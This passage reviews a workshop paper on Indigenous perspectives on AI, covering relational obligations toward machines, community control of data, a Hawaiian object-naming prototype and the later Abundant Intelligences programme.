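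Some contributors questioned the idea that an AI system is simply a tool. Several of their traditions recognize obligations between people and animals, rivers or stones, so they asked whether people could have such obligations towards machines and the materials in them. Alignment research usually starts with what a person wants from a system, which leaves little room for that question. The paper also proposed guidelines under which communities would control data about themselves. Individual consent forms do not provide this control, because one person's recording of a ceremony may reveal knowledge that belongs to the whole community. The idea of Indigenous data sovereignty predated the workshops, so the paper's contribution was to apply it to AI design.

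The participants refused to speak for all Indigenous cultures. The paper states that there is no single Indigenous perspective and that reading it cannot replace a relationship with a particular community. This is a good reply to the objection about one person speaking for a culture, but it makes the work harder to use. The paper does not give developers one rule for every market, and a protocol that suits a Hawaiian community may be wrong for a Lakota one.

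Most of the paper consists of guidelines, essays and designs, so we cannot judge it by accuracy or bias scores. No test score would answer the philosophical question of whether AI researchers should think of machines as relations, either. The paper does include a prototype app that names photographed objects in Hawaiian, which shows that the discussions could lead to software.

Some of the same people made the clearest later use of the work. Lewis and the Māori researcher Hēmi Whaanga went on to lead Abundant Intelligences, an international research programme that uses Indigenous knowledge to develop new approaches to AI. It would be a stronger sign of influence if an alignment team with no connection to the workshops changed its methods because of the paper. That team would need permission to use a community's knowledge, which the community could refuse.
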